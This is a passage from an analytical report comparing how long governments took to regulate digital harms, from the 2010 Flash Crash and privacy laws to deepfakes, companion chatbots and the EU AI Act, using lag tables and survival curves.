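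The system also became less complete soon after it was finished. The part that connected trades to customers went live in May 2024, according to WatersTechnology's *Finra clears hurdle with CAT launch, but several others remain*. In February 2025 the SEC let the exchanges stop collecting the names and addresses of individual Americans, and in January 2026 it made the change permanent and extended it to other customers. Critics had argued that the database threatened investors' privacy and would attract hackers. Regulators can still get names from an older system, but they have to request them.

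In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the audit trail's funding arrangement but left the database running, according to Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025). FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model* explains that the court did so mainly because the SEC had not justified letting exchanges pass their share of the cost on to brokers. A brokers' association and the trading firm Citadel Securities then challenged another SEC order on the audit trail, with support from 12 members of Congress (Cotton, *Brief of Senator Tom Cotton and 11 Other Members of Congress*, 2026).

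On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to repeal the original rule and run the database itself with money from Congress, according to Randall's *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (2026). Exchanges and brokers would keep reporting much the same data. The public can comment until 25 January 2027, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). The SEC is still deciding who should own and pay for this part of the response to the Flash Crash, more than 16 years after it happened.

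### Germany and the European Union

European governments had to legislate, and they took longer. Germany acted first, passing a law on high-frequency trading on 28 February 2013 that took effect on 15 May. The law required high-frequency firms to have a licence and label the orders their algorithms produced, and it required exchanges to charge extra for excessive numbers of orders.

The European Commission proposed EU-wide rules in October 2011 as part of a large revision of financial law known as MiFID II. The EU adopted MiFID II on 15 May 2014. It requires trading firms to test their algorithms and be able to cancel all their orders at once, and exchanges to be able to halt trading when prices move sharply. The rules were due to apply in January 2017, but regulators and firms had not finished the computer systems they needed, so the EU postponed them to 3 January 2018. Germany's law began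 to apply 36 months after the Flash Crash, which was an American event, and the EU's rules 91 months after it.

Controls of this kind did not prevent a sudden fall in European shares on 2 May 2022. A Citigroup trader in London meant to sell shares worth $58 million but created an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it and let the rest through to an algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion worth of shares before the trader cancelled the order. Britain, which had kept most of the EU's rules after leaving, fined the bank £61.6 million two years later.

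### A withdrawn rule and an unfinished ban

The Flash Crash began in the futures market, yet the CFTC was slower than the SEC to write rules for automated traders. The CFTC asked for comments in 2013 and proposed a regulation on 24 November 2015. The proposal would have required some trading firms to register, test their software and keep their source code available for the agency to inspect without a subpoena. Firms objected strongly because the code contains their strategies. A revised version in 2016 made it harder for the agency to inspect the code but did not satisfy the firms.

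The CFTC withdrew the proposal in June 2020 and adopted three general principles that December, 127 months after the crash. These require exchanges to have rules that prevent, detect and limit disruptions caused by electronic trading, but place no direct duties on traders. Supporters could point out that futures exchanges already had good safeguards, including the five-second pause of 2010, so going without the proposed regulation may have done little harm.

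The SEC has left another proposal, a ban on "flash orders", open for even longer. When an exchange couldn't match the best price elsewhere, it showed a customer's flash order to its own members for up to half a second before sending it to another market. Members with fast computers could use that early look. Senator Charles Schumer asked the SEC to act in July 2009, and on 17 September the agency proposed the ban. By then Nasdaq and another large exchange had already stopped offering flash orders in shares, and the main remaining operator stopped in 2011. The SEC never adopted the ban. Much of the practice disappeared anyway, but because exchanges had stopped voluntarily, they remained free to bring it back.

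### The cost of speed races

The problem that took longest to attract a rule occurs many times an hour. Suppose the price of the E-mini, a stock-index future traded in Chicago, rises. A fund in New York that tracks the same index should rise too, but for a few thousandths of a second, offers to sell it remain at the old price. The firm that posted one of those offers tries to cancel it while its rivals try to accept it. Exchanges process messages one at a time, so the outcome depends on whose message arrives first.

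Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim modelled this race in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015) as one between N equally fast firms reacting to the same news. One firm tries to cancel its old offer while the other N − 1 try to buy at that price, so it loses the race with probability (N − 1)/N, or nine times out of ten with ten firms. To cover the resulting losses, it sets a wider spread, which ordinary investors pay.

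The economists measured the opportunities in data on the E-mini and the New York fund from 2005 to 2011. Competition cut the median duration from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 in 2011, but the typical profit from each opportunity hardly changed. The economists estimated the total profit at about $75 million a year for this one pair of securities. One company spent about $300 million on a cable that cut the round trip between Chicago and New York from 16 milliseconds to 13.

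They proposed replacing continuous trading with frequent auctions, perhaps ten a second. Traders who submitted orders within the same tenth of a second would compete on price, so arriving a few microseconds earlier would seldom matter.

The 2015 estimate relied on price gaps, which can't show who was racing. Ordinary trading data also leave out the losers, because a failed attempt produces no trade. Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill solved this in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022) by using every message that firms sent to the London Stock Exchange over 43 trading days in 2015, including failed attempts. Two of them had worked at Britain's financial regulator, which had obtained the data.

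"Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading 'Arms Race'" found about 537 races a day between high-speed traders for each stock in the FTSE 100 index, or roughly one a minute. A typical race lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses. Races made up about a fifth of trading volume, and the average prize was tiny. Even so, the paper estimated that ending the races would reduce investors' cost of trading by 17%, and that the races were worth about $5 billion a year in share markets worldwide. The global figure assumes that other markets resemble London's in 2015.

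The cost is about 0.0042% of the value traded, or 42 pence on a £10,000 trade. This figure is not the net effect of high-speed trading. Terrence Hendershott, Charles Jones and Albert Menkveld found in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (2011) that automation had narrowed spreads on large American stocks. Investors may therefore be better off than before trading was automated while still paying more than they need to.

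No major regulator has required frequent auctions. In 2016 the SEC approved an exchange, IEX, that delays incoming orders by 350 millionths of a second to reduce speed advantages, but its share of trading is small. Taiwan's stock exchange held auctions every few seconds until March 2020, when it switched to continuous trading. The SEC's new proposal for the audit trail would let most brokers' clocks differ from official time by up to 50 milliseconds, according to Legis1. That is thousands of times longer than a typical race, so brokers' records alone could not show who was first.

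### Why the sudden harms came first

The table gives the months from each starting date to adoption and to the day the main duties applied.

| Harm | Clock starts | Response | Months to adoption | Months to duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market crash, US | 19 Oct 1987 | Market-wide halts, Oct 1988 | 12 | 12 |
| Collapse of single stocks, US | Flash Crash, 6 May 2010 | Trading pauses | 1 (35 days) | 1 (36 days) |
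| Collapse of single stocks, US | Flash Crash, 6 May 2010 | Price bands | 24 | 35 |
| Scattered trading records, US | Flash Crash, 6 May 2010 | Audit trail | 26 | 170 |
| Unchecked orders, US | SEC proposal, 13 Jan 2010 | Pre-trade checks | 9 | 18 |
| Faulty software, US | Knight's loss, 1 Aug 2012 | Systems rule for exchanges | 27 | 39 |
| High-speed trading, Germany | Flash Crash, 6 May 2010 | National law | 33 | 36 |
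| Algorithmic trading, EU | Flash Crash, 6 May 2010 | MiFID II | 48 | 91 |
| Automated futures trading, US | Flash Crash, 6 May 2010 | Principles for exchanges | 127 | 128 or more |
| Flash orders, US | SEC proposal, 17 Sept 2009 | None | open, over 206 | open |
| Speed races, US | Budish study, Nov 2015 | None | open, over 132 | open |

American regulators were able to respond quickly in some cases because they already had the authority to act. A lack of authority doesn't explain the slow responses, since the SEC had broadly the same powers over flash orders and speed races as over trading pauses.

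The visibility of the harm explains more. Anyone could see on 6 May 2010 that a large company's shares were worth more than a penny, and exchanges could count the bad trades that evening. Counting speed races was impossible until a regulator obtained messages that the public never sees. An investor who pays an extra 42 pence has no way of noticing it and no reason to complain.

The exchanges' interests differed too. After the Flash Crash they needed investors to trust their prices again, and they drafted the trading pauses in 12 days. But they earn money from speed races by selling faster data feeds and space for traders' computers next to their own. A ban would also impose large losses on a few firms to produce millions of small savings, and those firms are well able to lobby against it.

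Trading pauses were also cheap and easy to reverse, whereas frequent auctions would change how every trade takes place, and economists still disagree about the side effects. The crash that led to the pauses also prompted the audit trail, which the SEC proposed within three weeks. But exchanges and brokers had to build it and pay for it, and they were still disputing the cost long after the public had lost interest.

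## The lags side by side, and what explains the differences

In 27 cases where a digital harm led to a binding response, the median wait was 51 months. Six other harms, one of them documented in 1973, have had no such response, and counting them raises the median to 65 months.

The table has one row for each harm in each place. Each lag starts at the earliest public warning, study or official step with a firm date, and ends when a government adopts the first binding law, rule or order against the harm. Open cases run to 5 December 2026. The table omits harms first documented in another country, such as those behind Australia's laws and the EU's trading rules, because residents of neither place experienced the whole lag. It also omits fines for breaking a general law that has its own row, such as Ireland's fines on Meta.

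"Order" marks a decision or settlement that binds one company, so the response is also the sanction. A dash means no date is known. Some dates are known only to the month, so a count may be off by a month.

| Harm and place | Evidence | Adopted | Applied | First sanction | Months to adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading: collapse of single stocks, US | May 2010 | June 2010 | June 2010 | – | 1 |
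| Privacy: data breaches, California | Apr 2002 | Sept 2002 | July 2003 | – | 5 |
| Trading: unchecked orders, US | Jan 2010 | Nov 2010 | July 2011 | Oct 2013 | 9 |
| Privacy: biometric data, Illinois | Dec 2007 | Oct 2008 | Oct 2008 | Dec 2016 | 10 |
| Trading: market-wide crash, US | Oct 1987 | Oct 1988 | Oct 1988 | – | 12 |
| Social media: hate speech, Germany | Sept 2015 | June 2017 | Jan 2018 | July 2019 | 21 |
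| Advertising: housing ads (targeting), US | Oct 2016 | July 2018 | July 2018 | order | 21 |
| Trading: scattered records, US | May 2010 | July 2012 | July 2024 | – | 26 |
| Trading: faulty exchange software, US | Aug 2012 | Nov 2014 | Nov 2015 | – | 27 |
| Privacy: commercial data, California | Dec 2015 | June 2018 | Jan 2020 | Aug 2022 | 30 |
| Privacy: children's data, US | Mar 1996 | Oct 1998 | Apr 2000 | Apr 2001 | 31 |
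| Advertising: housing ads (delivery), US | Apr 2019 | June 2022 | Jan 2023 | order | 39 |
| Privacy: Facebook apps, US | Dec 2015 | July 2019 | Apr 2020 | order | 43 |
| Advertising: Google's ad technology, EU | June 2021 | Sept 2025 | Sept 2025 | order | 51 |
| Advertising: political ads, US | Sept 2017 | Dec 2022 | Mar 2023 | – | 63 |
| Social media: terrorist content, EU | Dec 2015 | Apr 2021 | June 2022 | – | 65 |
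| Advertising: political ads, EU | Oct 2018 | Mar 2024 | Oct 2025 | – | 65 |
| Privacy: commercial data, EU | Nov 2010 | Apr 2016 | May 2018 | by Jan 2019 | 65 |
| Social media: harm to teenagers, UK | May 2017 | Oct 2023 | July 2025 | by Dec 2025 | 77 |
| Social media: illegal posts, EU | May 2016 | Oct 2022 | Feb 2024 | Dec 2025 | 77 |
| Advertising: tracking, EU | Feb 1996 | July 2002 | Oct 2003 | Jan 2014 | 77 |
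| Privacy: federal records, US | July 1966 | Dec 1974 | Sept 1975 | – | 101 |
| Social media: incitement, Myanmar | Mar 2018 | – | – | – | open, over 104 |
| Social media: harm to teenagers, US | Nov 2017 | Aug 2026 | Aug 2026 | order | 105 |
| Privacy: data brokers, California | May 2014 | Oct 2023 | Aug 2026 | – | 112 |
| Trading: automated futures trading, US | May 2010 | Dec 2020 | early 2021 | – | 127 |
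| Trading: speed races, US | Nov 2015 | – | – | – | open, over 132 |
| Privacy: data brokers, US | May 2014 | – | – | – | open, over 150 |
| Privacy: data breaches, all US states | Apr 2002 | Mar 2018 | June 2018 | – | 191 |
| Trading: flash orders, US | Sept 2009 | – | – | – | open, over 206 |
| Advertising: Google's ad technology, US | Dec 2007 | Sept 2026 | not yet | order | 224 |
| Advertising: tracking, US | Feb 1996 | – | – | – | open, over 369 |
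| Privacy: commercial data, US | July 1973 | – | – | – | open, over 640 |

The closed cases range from 35 days to 18 years and 8 months.

### What the open cases change

A survival curve shows what share of cases still has no response after a given time. It starts at 100% and steps down with each response. An open case counts as unanswered for as long as it has lasted so far, then drops out of the calculation without counting as a response.

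Whenever cases get a response, the share still waiting is multiplied by (n − d)/n, where n is the number of cases under observation and d is the number that get a response at that moment. The first response leaves 32 of 33 cases waiting, or 97%. After 101 months, 22 cases have had a response and 11 of 33 are still waiting, or 33%. The Myanmar case drops out at 104 months, so ten cases remain under observation when the Meta judgment comes at 105 months. The share then falls to nine-tenths of 33%, or 30%.

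| Time since the evidence | Still waiting, closed cases only | Still waiting, all cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 81% | 85% |
| 2 years | 74% | 79% |
| 5 years | 48% | 58% |
| 10 years | 11% | 27% |
| 20 years | 0% | 12% |

Leaving out the open cases changes the results little for the first two years but a lot after ten. The method assumes that an open case is as likely to close as any other that has waited as long. That's doubtful for flash orders, because exchanges mostly stopped offering them and the SEC has little reason to finish its ban.

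These percentages describe 33 well-known disputes with good records, not a random sample, so they don't give the odds for the next harm. The set leaves out problems that a regulator quietly fixed in a month and harms that nobody documented. The cases also overlap, since three start with the Flash Crash and at least six centre on Facebook.

The medians also depend on what counts as a response and when each case is taken to start. If only general rules count, and not orders against one company, the median for all cases rises from 65 months to 77. Starting the American Google case at the 2023 federal lawsuit instead of the 2007 dissent would cut the median for closed cases from 51 months to 44 but leave the median for all cases at 65.

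The median lag in the table is 77 months for the eight cases first documented before 2005 and 65 months for the 25 first documented later. These figures don't support the claim that regulators have become slower, but eight cases are too few to show that they have become faster.

### Where the time went

With open cases included, the median wait was 26 months in trading, 63 in advertising, 65 in privacy and 77 in social media. Delays also occurred at different stages in different fields.

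For social media, the decision took most of the time. Britain's government published its first proposals five months after the 2017 charity survey, and Parliament passed the Online Safety Act 72 months after those proposals. In the United States, the decision took 57 of the 59 months that followed the Facebook leak.

In advertising, more of the delay came before governments brought a case or after they adopted a rule. In the American Google case, 181 of the 224 months passed before the federal government sued. The EU adopted its first cookie rule comparatively quickly, but the first known fine came more than 11 years later.

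Congress accounts for the longest delays in privacy, since a government committee had described the problem with commercial data by 1973. Illinois, by contrast, legislated on biometric data within 10 months, but the first class-action settlement came 98 months after that.

Trading regulators generally decided quickly, but the audit trail took 26 months to adopt and another 144 to build. The trading pauses could start the day after the SEC approved them, so the trade-off Friedman suspected between quick decisions and quick implementation is not a general rule.

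### Testing the explanations on matched pairs

A matched pair is two cases that are alike in most respects but differ in the factor being tested. No real pair matches perfectly, but comparing two decisions by the same agency or the same Congress removes many other differences.

Regulators were generally quicker when they could use existing powers. The median wait was 43 months in those 15 cases, against 77 months in the 18 that needed a new law. Eight of the 15 cases involved trading, and without them the median rises to 51 months. Existing authority probably helps, but it isn't enough, since the SEC had it over flash orders and never finished the ban. It also isn't essential, since California passed its breach law within five months.

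Of these cases, Cambridge Analytica comes closest to an experiment on trigger events. No American regulator announced an investigation after the first press report in 2015, but the FTC confirmed one within nine days of the more dramatic account in 2018. The company, the agency and its powers were the same both times. However, trigger events often fail to prompt action. Facebook's disclosure of Russian political advertisements was a national scandal, and Congress still hasn't passed the Honest Ads Act.

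In some pairs, such as the Flash Crash and the speed races, the harm that was easier to measure also got a quicker response. The FTC's privacy surveys are a counterexample. The agency counted bad practices on children's sites in 1998 and on general sites in 2000, but Congress passed a law only for children. A harm that is hard to measure also gets a later evidence date, which makes its recorded lag shorter than the real one.

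Children are a more clearly defined group of victims than internet users in general, which may be why Congress acted for them. But being clearly defined helps a group little without political influence. The Rohingya were a clearly defined group, and the state that should have protected them was attacking them. The victims of California's payroll breach had influence because they included the legislators who wrote the law.

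Industry opposition is the explanation with the best single pair of cases to support it. The Senate's 1974 privacy bill covered both government and companies until business groups objected, and Congress then passed it for federal records alone. But Watergate could explain the narrower law equally well, because it was a scandal about government files. Opposition is also hard to separate from cost, since companies fight hardest against the rules that would cost them most.

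Constitutional limits explain much of the difference between Germany and the United States on hate speech, but they can't explain why the United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law. Twenty-three states have comprehensive privacy laws, and Congress has regulated children's data.

None of standing authority, trigger events, measurable harm or concentrated victims guarantees a quick response, because each was present in at least one case where regulators were slow. Industry opposition and constitutional limits remain reasons for delay in particular cases. Comparing pairs of cases can't show how much each factor matters. Six yes-or-no factors can combine in 64 ways, nearly twice the number of cases, and someone who picks pairs after seeing the results can find one to support almost any theory.

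### Slower hazards: asbestos, lead and mercury

Regulators have sometimes taken much longer to respond to physical hazards. In the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), experts on 14 hazards date the early warnings and trace what governments did about them. Gee and Greenberg's chapter, *Asbestos*, starts with Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector who reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was injuring workers. Official inquiries in 1912 and 1917 found too little evidence to act. By 1918, American and Canadian insurers were refusing to cover asbestos workers.

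In 1931, Britain adopted dust controls, 33 years after Deane's report. By then a government study had found the lung disease asbestosis in 66% of workers with at least 20 years in the job. Inspectors brought only two prosecutions under the rules between 1931 and 1968. The government decided to ban white asbestos in 1998, a century after Deane's warning, according to the introduction to the EEA's *Late lessons from early warnings*.

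Part of this delay arose because lung cancer appeared 20 to 25 years after a worker's first exposure, and by then factories had changed their dust controls. Each study therefore described conditions that no longer existed, and companies could argue that the new ones were safe. Research on social media has the same problem. The best causal study of Facebook and students' mental health appeared in 2022 but examined Facebook as it was from 2004 to 2006.

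The EEA's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) added more cases. Experts warned about lead in petrol at an American hearing in 1925, and countries began phasing it out in the 1970s. In Minamata, Japan, officials identified a new disease in 1956 and attributed it to a chemical factory's waste. The factory stopped the process responsible 12 years later. The government knew the source but did not act sooner because it put industrial growth first.

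The length of a lag can depend heavily on the starting date. For vinyl chloride, which is used to make plastic, the contents list of the EEA's *Lessons from health hazards* describes governments' response in 1974 as "swift", but dates the early warnings to between 1930 and 1961.

The editors and their advisers chose these topics mostly because governments had ignored good warnings, so the average of the intervals wouldn't be a typical lag. The 2013 volume tried to correct for this by examining 88 alleged false alarms. It found only four cases, including saccharin and the 1976 American swine flu scare, in which a government had regulated a risk that turned out not to justify it. This is useful evidence that regulators don't constantly overreact, but it doesn't show that most warnings are right, because the four cases exclude false alarms that regulators correctly ignored.

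### Chemicals in the European Union

EU chemicals law is a cleaner test of standing authority, because the European Commission already has the power to act, receives a scientific opinion from an expert agency and faces a legal deadline. A company that wants to keep using certain very dangerous substances must apply for authorisation. The Commission has three months from the agency's opinion to draft a decision, but it took 14.5 months on average. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the risk management of dangerous chemical substances* called this a systemic failure and maladministration. Companies that applied on time could keep using the substance while they waited, so they often benefited from the delay.

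The Commission blamed a flood of applications, disagreements among member states and court rulings that forced it to reassess pending files. The Ombudsman was not convinced that the Commission was unable to meet the deadline and criticised it for failing to address its slow internal procedures.

Restrictions, which limit a substance for everyone, are somewhat faster. According to the European Commission's *Reply by the Commission to the European Ombudsman's Own initiative inquiry*, drafts took an average of 9.9 months after the agency's opinion, and the five slowest averaged 24.9 months.

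The campaign groups ClientEarth and the European Environmental Bureau (EEB) report longer delays than the Commission does. They looked at 22 substances or groups of substances that the Commission promised in 2022 to prioritise, and found that it had missed a three-month deadline for about a third of them, taking two years on average in those cases. Their average is longer at least partly because it covers only the late files, whereas the Commission's covers all its restrictions up to late 2023.

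The EEB's *Restrictions Roadblock report* (2026) puts the cumulative delay at 167 months across six files, an average of about 28 months each. Tsakalogianni (2026) writes in *Four years later* that the Ombudsman found this pattern to be maladministration, but that finding concerned authorisations, not restrictions.

### Has American rulemaking become slower?

American agencies keep poor records of how long their rules take. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, examined 16 important rules in *Federal Rulemaking* (2009). The rules took about four years on average, ranging from one year to nearly 14, but the GAO warned that the sample was not representative.

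The GAO's later study, *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), found that standards issued between 1981 and 2010 took from 15 months to 19 years, and more than seven years on average. Congress had set a timetable for nine of the 58 standards, and those took half as long, according to Littler's *Senate Hearing Examines Problems with Pace of OSHA Rulemaking*. Congress may have set timetables for the standards it cared about most, so the deadlines don't necessarily explain the whole difference.

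The GAO counts from when an agency begins work, so its figures exclude any years before officials took up the problem. Even so, its averages of four and seven years fall on either side of the median for the 33 digital cases, which is about five and a half years. By this standard, regulators don't look unusually slow to respond to digital harms.

Many legal scholars believe that American rulemaking has "ossified", meaning that courts, Congress and the White House have added so many requirements that agencies struggle to finish important rules. Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, checked this against rules that the Department of the Interior proposed between 1950 and 1990. They drew survival curves for the time from proposal to final rule:

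| Period of proposal | Final within 200 days | Final within 1 year | Time for 90% to become final |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–1975 | about 80% | about 90% | 1 year |
| 1976–1990 | about 40% | about 65% | 2 years |

The department became slower, but it also issued over 50% more rules a year in the later period and completed nearly the same share of its proposals (88%, compared with 89% earlier). Yackee and Yackee concluded that the evidence of a serious problem was weak, since most rules still took less than a year. Their curves leave out withdrawn proposals, which makes both periods look faster. This probably doesn't distort the comparison much, because the completion rates were similar.

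Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, replied that the theory was only about high-stakes rules, roughly a hundred a year, and that a department's average hides them. Pierce also objected to measuring from the proposal. In a study of 90 rules from the Environmental Protection Agency, work took an average of four years before the proposal and one and a half years after it. Pierce applied that ratio to the Interior Department and suggested that most of its rules took six to eight years in all. That estimate goes too far, because the ratio comes from air-pollution rules and Pierce accepts that most rules are uncontroversial.

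Rulemaking can be fast or slow depending on the rule. The Cato Institute found that the median rule took 401 days from its first appearance on the government's agenda to its final version, and only 1.7% took over ten years. The campaign group Public Citizen found that rules with large economic effects took an average of about two and a half years from the same starting point, according to Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016). Agencies can move much faster in an emergency, and the GAO reported that they expedited 55 rules in response to COVID-19.

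The revision of the children's privacy rule fits Pierce's account well. The FTC took 54 months from opening its review to publishing a proposal. It published the final amendments 15 months later, an unremarkable interval by the Interior Department's later standards.

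## How quickly governments have responded to AI harms so far

The record on AI is short, but governments' response times already range from 10 days to more than seven years. Ten days after ChatGPT leaked information about its users, Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. Congress took 89 months to pass a law against sexual deepfakes, which are fake intimate images or videos of real people made with AI.

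### Counting from a capability instead of a harm

An informal analysis posted online in 2026 measured how long governments took to respond to six technical milestones, including the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, a milestone in driverless cars, and AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. For the United States, the EU, Britain and China, it recorded when officials first formally recognised each capability and when the first binding rule took effect. The data ended in December 2025, and the analysis kept milestones with no binding rule by then as open cases.

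China was the fastest wherever it had a binding rule. Its rules on generative AI took effect 8.5 months after ChatGPT's release and 5 months after GPT-4's. The EU's median response time was between 32 and 62 months. The United States and Britain had too many open cases to have a median. None of the four had a binding rule aimed at tools like AlphaFold 2.

The analysis gives two median response times for China, 10.2 months and 31 months. The higher figure comes from "collapsing" the milestones, presumably by merging those covered by the same rule. With only six milestones, a choice like this can triple the median, so neither figure reliably shows how fast China regulates AI.

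Even the individual lags can be misleading. The 8.5-month and 5-month lags both end with the same Chinese rule, in August 2023, and GPT-4's is shorter only because OpenAI released it later. The EU's AI Act causes the same problem on a larger scale because it counts as the response to several milestones, so the most recent ones appear to get the quickest response.

A lag measured from when a capability appeared also includes the time before anyone was hurt, so the absence of rules on AlphaFold 2 counts as slowness even though there is no well-documented case of the system injuring anyone. The lag can even be negative, as with the AI Act, which the European Commission proposed 19 months before ChatGPT came out. Measuring from capabilities is useful for judging whether governments look ahead, but a comparison with the platforms has to measure from harms.

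### Sexual deepfakes

On 11 December 2017 the news site Motherboard reported that a Reddit user called "deepfakes" was using free machine-learning software to put actresses' faces into pornographic videos. In October 2019 the Dutch company Deeptrace made the first systematic count and found 14,678 deepfake videos online, 96% of them pornographic.

Virginia responded first. In March 2019, 15 months after the Motherboard report, it extended its ban on sharing intimate images without consent to cover fakes. Almost every state now has criminal rules on deepfakes, according to IAPP.

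Congress was much slower. A senator introduced a bill in December 2018, but it did not advance. In autumn 2023, girls at schools in New Jersey and Texas discovered that classmates had made fake nude pictures of them, and in January 2024 fake images of the singer Taylor Swift spread across X. Senators introduced the Take It Down Act that June, and the president signed it on 19 May 2025. That was 89 months after the first report, but only 11 months after the bill was introduced.

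The ban on publishing such images took effect immediately, but platforms had another year to prepare. Since 19 May 2026 they have had to remove an image, and known identical copies, within 48 hours of a valid request. The FTC (2026) wrote to 15 large companies the week before to remind them. Platforms face a civil penalty of $53,088 per violation, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026).

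The FTC sent warning letters to a dozen websites as the duties began, Newsroom America reported, and the agency said in its guidance that it was already investigating violations. No penalty against a platform appears to have become public by early December. The law also shares a weakness with Germany's rules on hate speech in that it depends on complaints. A victim has to find the image first, and may have to request its removal again if someone edits it slightly.

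The law doesn't ban the software that makes these images. At the end of December 2025, users of X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress women and children in photographs, and governments then began to address the software itself. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026 and Malaysia followed a day later. Britain's Ofcom and the European Commission both opened investigations that month.

The EU then banned AI systems that produce such images. Legislators added the ban to a bill that the Commission had proposed in November 2025, before the Grok scandal, to simplify the AI Act. The Council, which represents national governments, gave its final approval on 29 June 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*. The ban has applied since 2 December, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*.

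Counting from January, the EU adopted a ban in about five months, one of the fastest responses in any of the fields. But it took 84 months counting from 26 June 2019, when Motherboard reported on an earlier "undressing" app called DeepNude. Grok was the trigger event, though officials could have read about the harm six and a half years before. It also helped that a suitable bill was already going through the legislature.

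A separate EU directive of May 2024 requires member states to make sharing deepfakes a crime, but they have until June 2027 to do so.

### Chatbots and teenagers

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, took his own life on 28 February 2024 after months of conversations with a character on Character.AI, an app that lets people talk to fictional personalities. The public learned of the case that October, when his mother sued the company. Later lawsuits revealed that a 13-year-old girl in Colorado who had used the same app had died in November 2023. Her family did not sue until September 2025.

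Character.AI and Google, which had close business ties with it, agreed in January 2026 to settle, so no court decided whether the app caused either death. But the families had an unusual kind of evidence in chat logs, which show exactly what the software wrote to a particular child, whereas the case against Instagram rested heavily on surveys and on averages across many users.

New York passed a law on AI companions in May 2025, less than seven months after the first lawsuit. The law applies to users of all ages and requires companies to detect signs of suicidal thinking and to remind people regularly that they are not talking to a human. In September the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how they protected children who used their chatbots.

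California's law, signed on 13 October 2025, goes further for minors. Companies must take steps to prevent sexually explicit content and must remind young users to take a break at least every three hours. People harmed by a violation can sue. The law came 19 months after Setzer's death and 11 months after the lawsuit, and it took effect in January 2026. The governor vetoed a stricter bill on the day he signed this one. It would have kept many companion chatbots away from children.

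This was far quicker than the 59 months American states took to obtain a judgment against Meta after the Facebook leak. Legislators had spent those years hearing about social media and children, and by 2025 they had draft language and active campaigners, and strongly wanted to avoid being late again. California's law is also modest, since a reminder to take a break costs a company much less than a two-hour daily limit.

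Companies have moved faster too. OpenAI introduced teen accounts in August 2026, about four years after it launched ChatGPT, while Meta introduced them on Instagram in 2024, 12 years after buying the app, according to the Associated Press' *A Reckoning on Social Media Addiction Came Late for Many Kids* (2026). OpenAI's version bans romantic conversations and any suggestion that the chatbot has feelings for the user.

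Counting from a product's launch exaggerates the difference between OpenAI and Instagram, because nobody had documented a harm on the first day. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old in California sued OpenAI over his death, and OpenAI introduced teen accounts 12 months later. Instagram introduced its teen accounts 36 months after the leak. Measured from the lawsuit and the leak, OpenAI was three times as fast, which is still a large improvement, but both companies acted voluntarily and neither step ends the decision lag.

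In October 2026, federal and state lawmakers were still working out how to regulate chatbots. Experts told the Associated Press that the protections in the Meta settlement would not carry over easily, because children use chatbots differently from social media.

### Italy's orders and China's rules

Italy acted on companion chatbots before any of these deaths. In February 2023 its data protection authority ordered the maker of Replika, an app that offers a virtual friend or partner, to stop processing Italians' data. One reason was that the app had no real age check and gave children unsuitable replies.

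The authority's order against OpenAI followed on 30 March 2023, ten days after a bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations and the payment details of a small share of subscribers. The authority also objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training its models on personal data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, then restored it on 28 April after adding an age question, clearer privacy information and a way for people to object to the use of their data.

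The regulator could move in days because the GDPR already gave it emergency powers. The underlying dispute took much longer. The regulator announced its €15 million fine in December 2024, 21 months after the leak, and OpenAI appealed. The changes made quickly were also easy to make, such as adding an age question, but nobody has an easy way to remove one person's data from a trained model.

China wrote new rules almost as quickly. The Cyberspace Administration, its internet regulator, published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023, and the final version took effect on 15 August. Providers must label generated content and keep it in line with "core socialist values". Services that could influence public opinion also need a security assessment.

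This is hard to count as a fast response to a harm, because no incident in China prompted it and OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT there. The government wanted to control what chatbots could write, and its agencies could issue the rules without a vote in the legislature. China's earlier rules on deepfakes are more relevant. Since January 2023, anyone offering software that edits faces or voices has had to tell users to get the consent of the person they are editing. Those rules took effect 28 months before the Take It Down Act passed.

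### The EU's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems by intended use, banning a few uses and imposing heavy duties on "high-risk" ones such as hiring, credit scoring and decisions on welfare benefits. It had no rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Legislators added a chapter on them after ChatGPT's release. The final Act is dated 13 June 2024 and entered into force that August.

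The table compares the Act with the EU's two other big digital laws, counting each from the Commission's proposal.

| Law | Proposed | Adopted | Duties apply | Months to adoption | Months to duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Jan 2012 | Apr 2016 | May 2018 | 51 | 76 |
| Digital Services Act | Dec 2020 | Oct 2022 | Feb 2024 | 22 | 38 |
| AI Act: general-purpose models | Apr 2021 | June 2024 | Aug 2025 | 37 | 51 |
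| AI Act: high-risk systems | Apr 2021 | June 2024 | Dec 2027 | 37 | 79 |
| AI Act: high-risk systems in products | Apr 2021 | June 2024 | Aug 2028 | 37 | 87 |

The EU adopted the AI Act faster than the GDPR but will have taken longer to apply its main duties. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The technical standards that explain how to comply were late, so in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay. Parliament voted for the amending law on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June, and it appeared in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026) on 24 July. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation (2025/0359) including measures prohibiting nudification apps*, it entered into force on 27 July, six days before companies would have had to comply.

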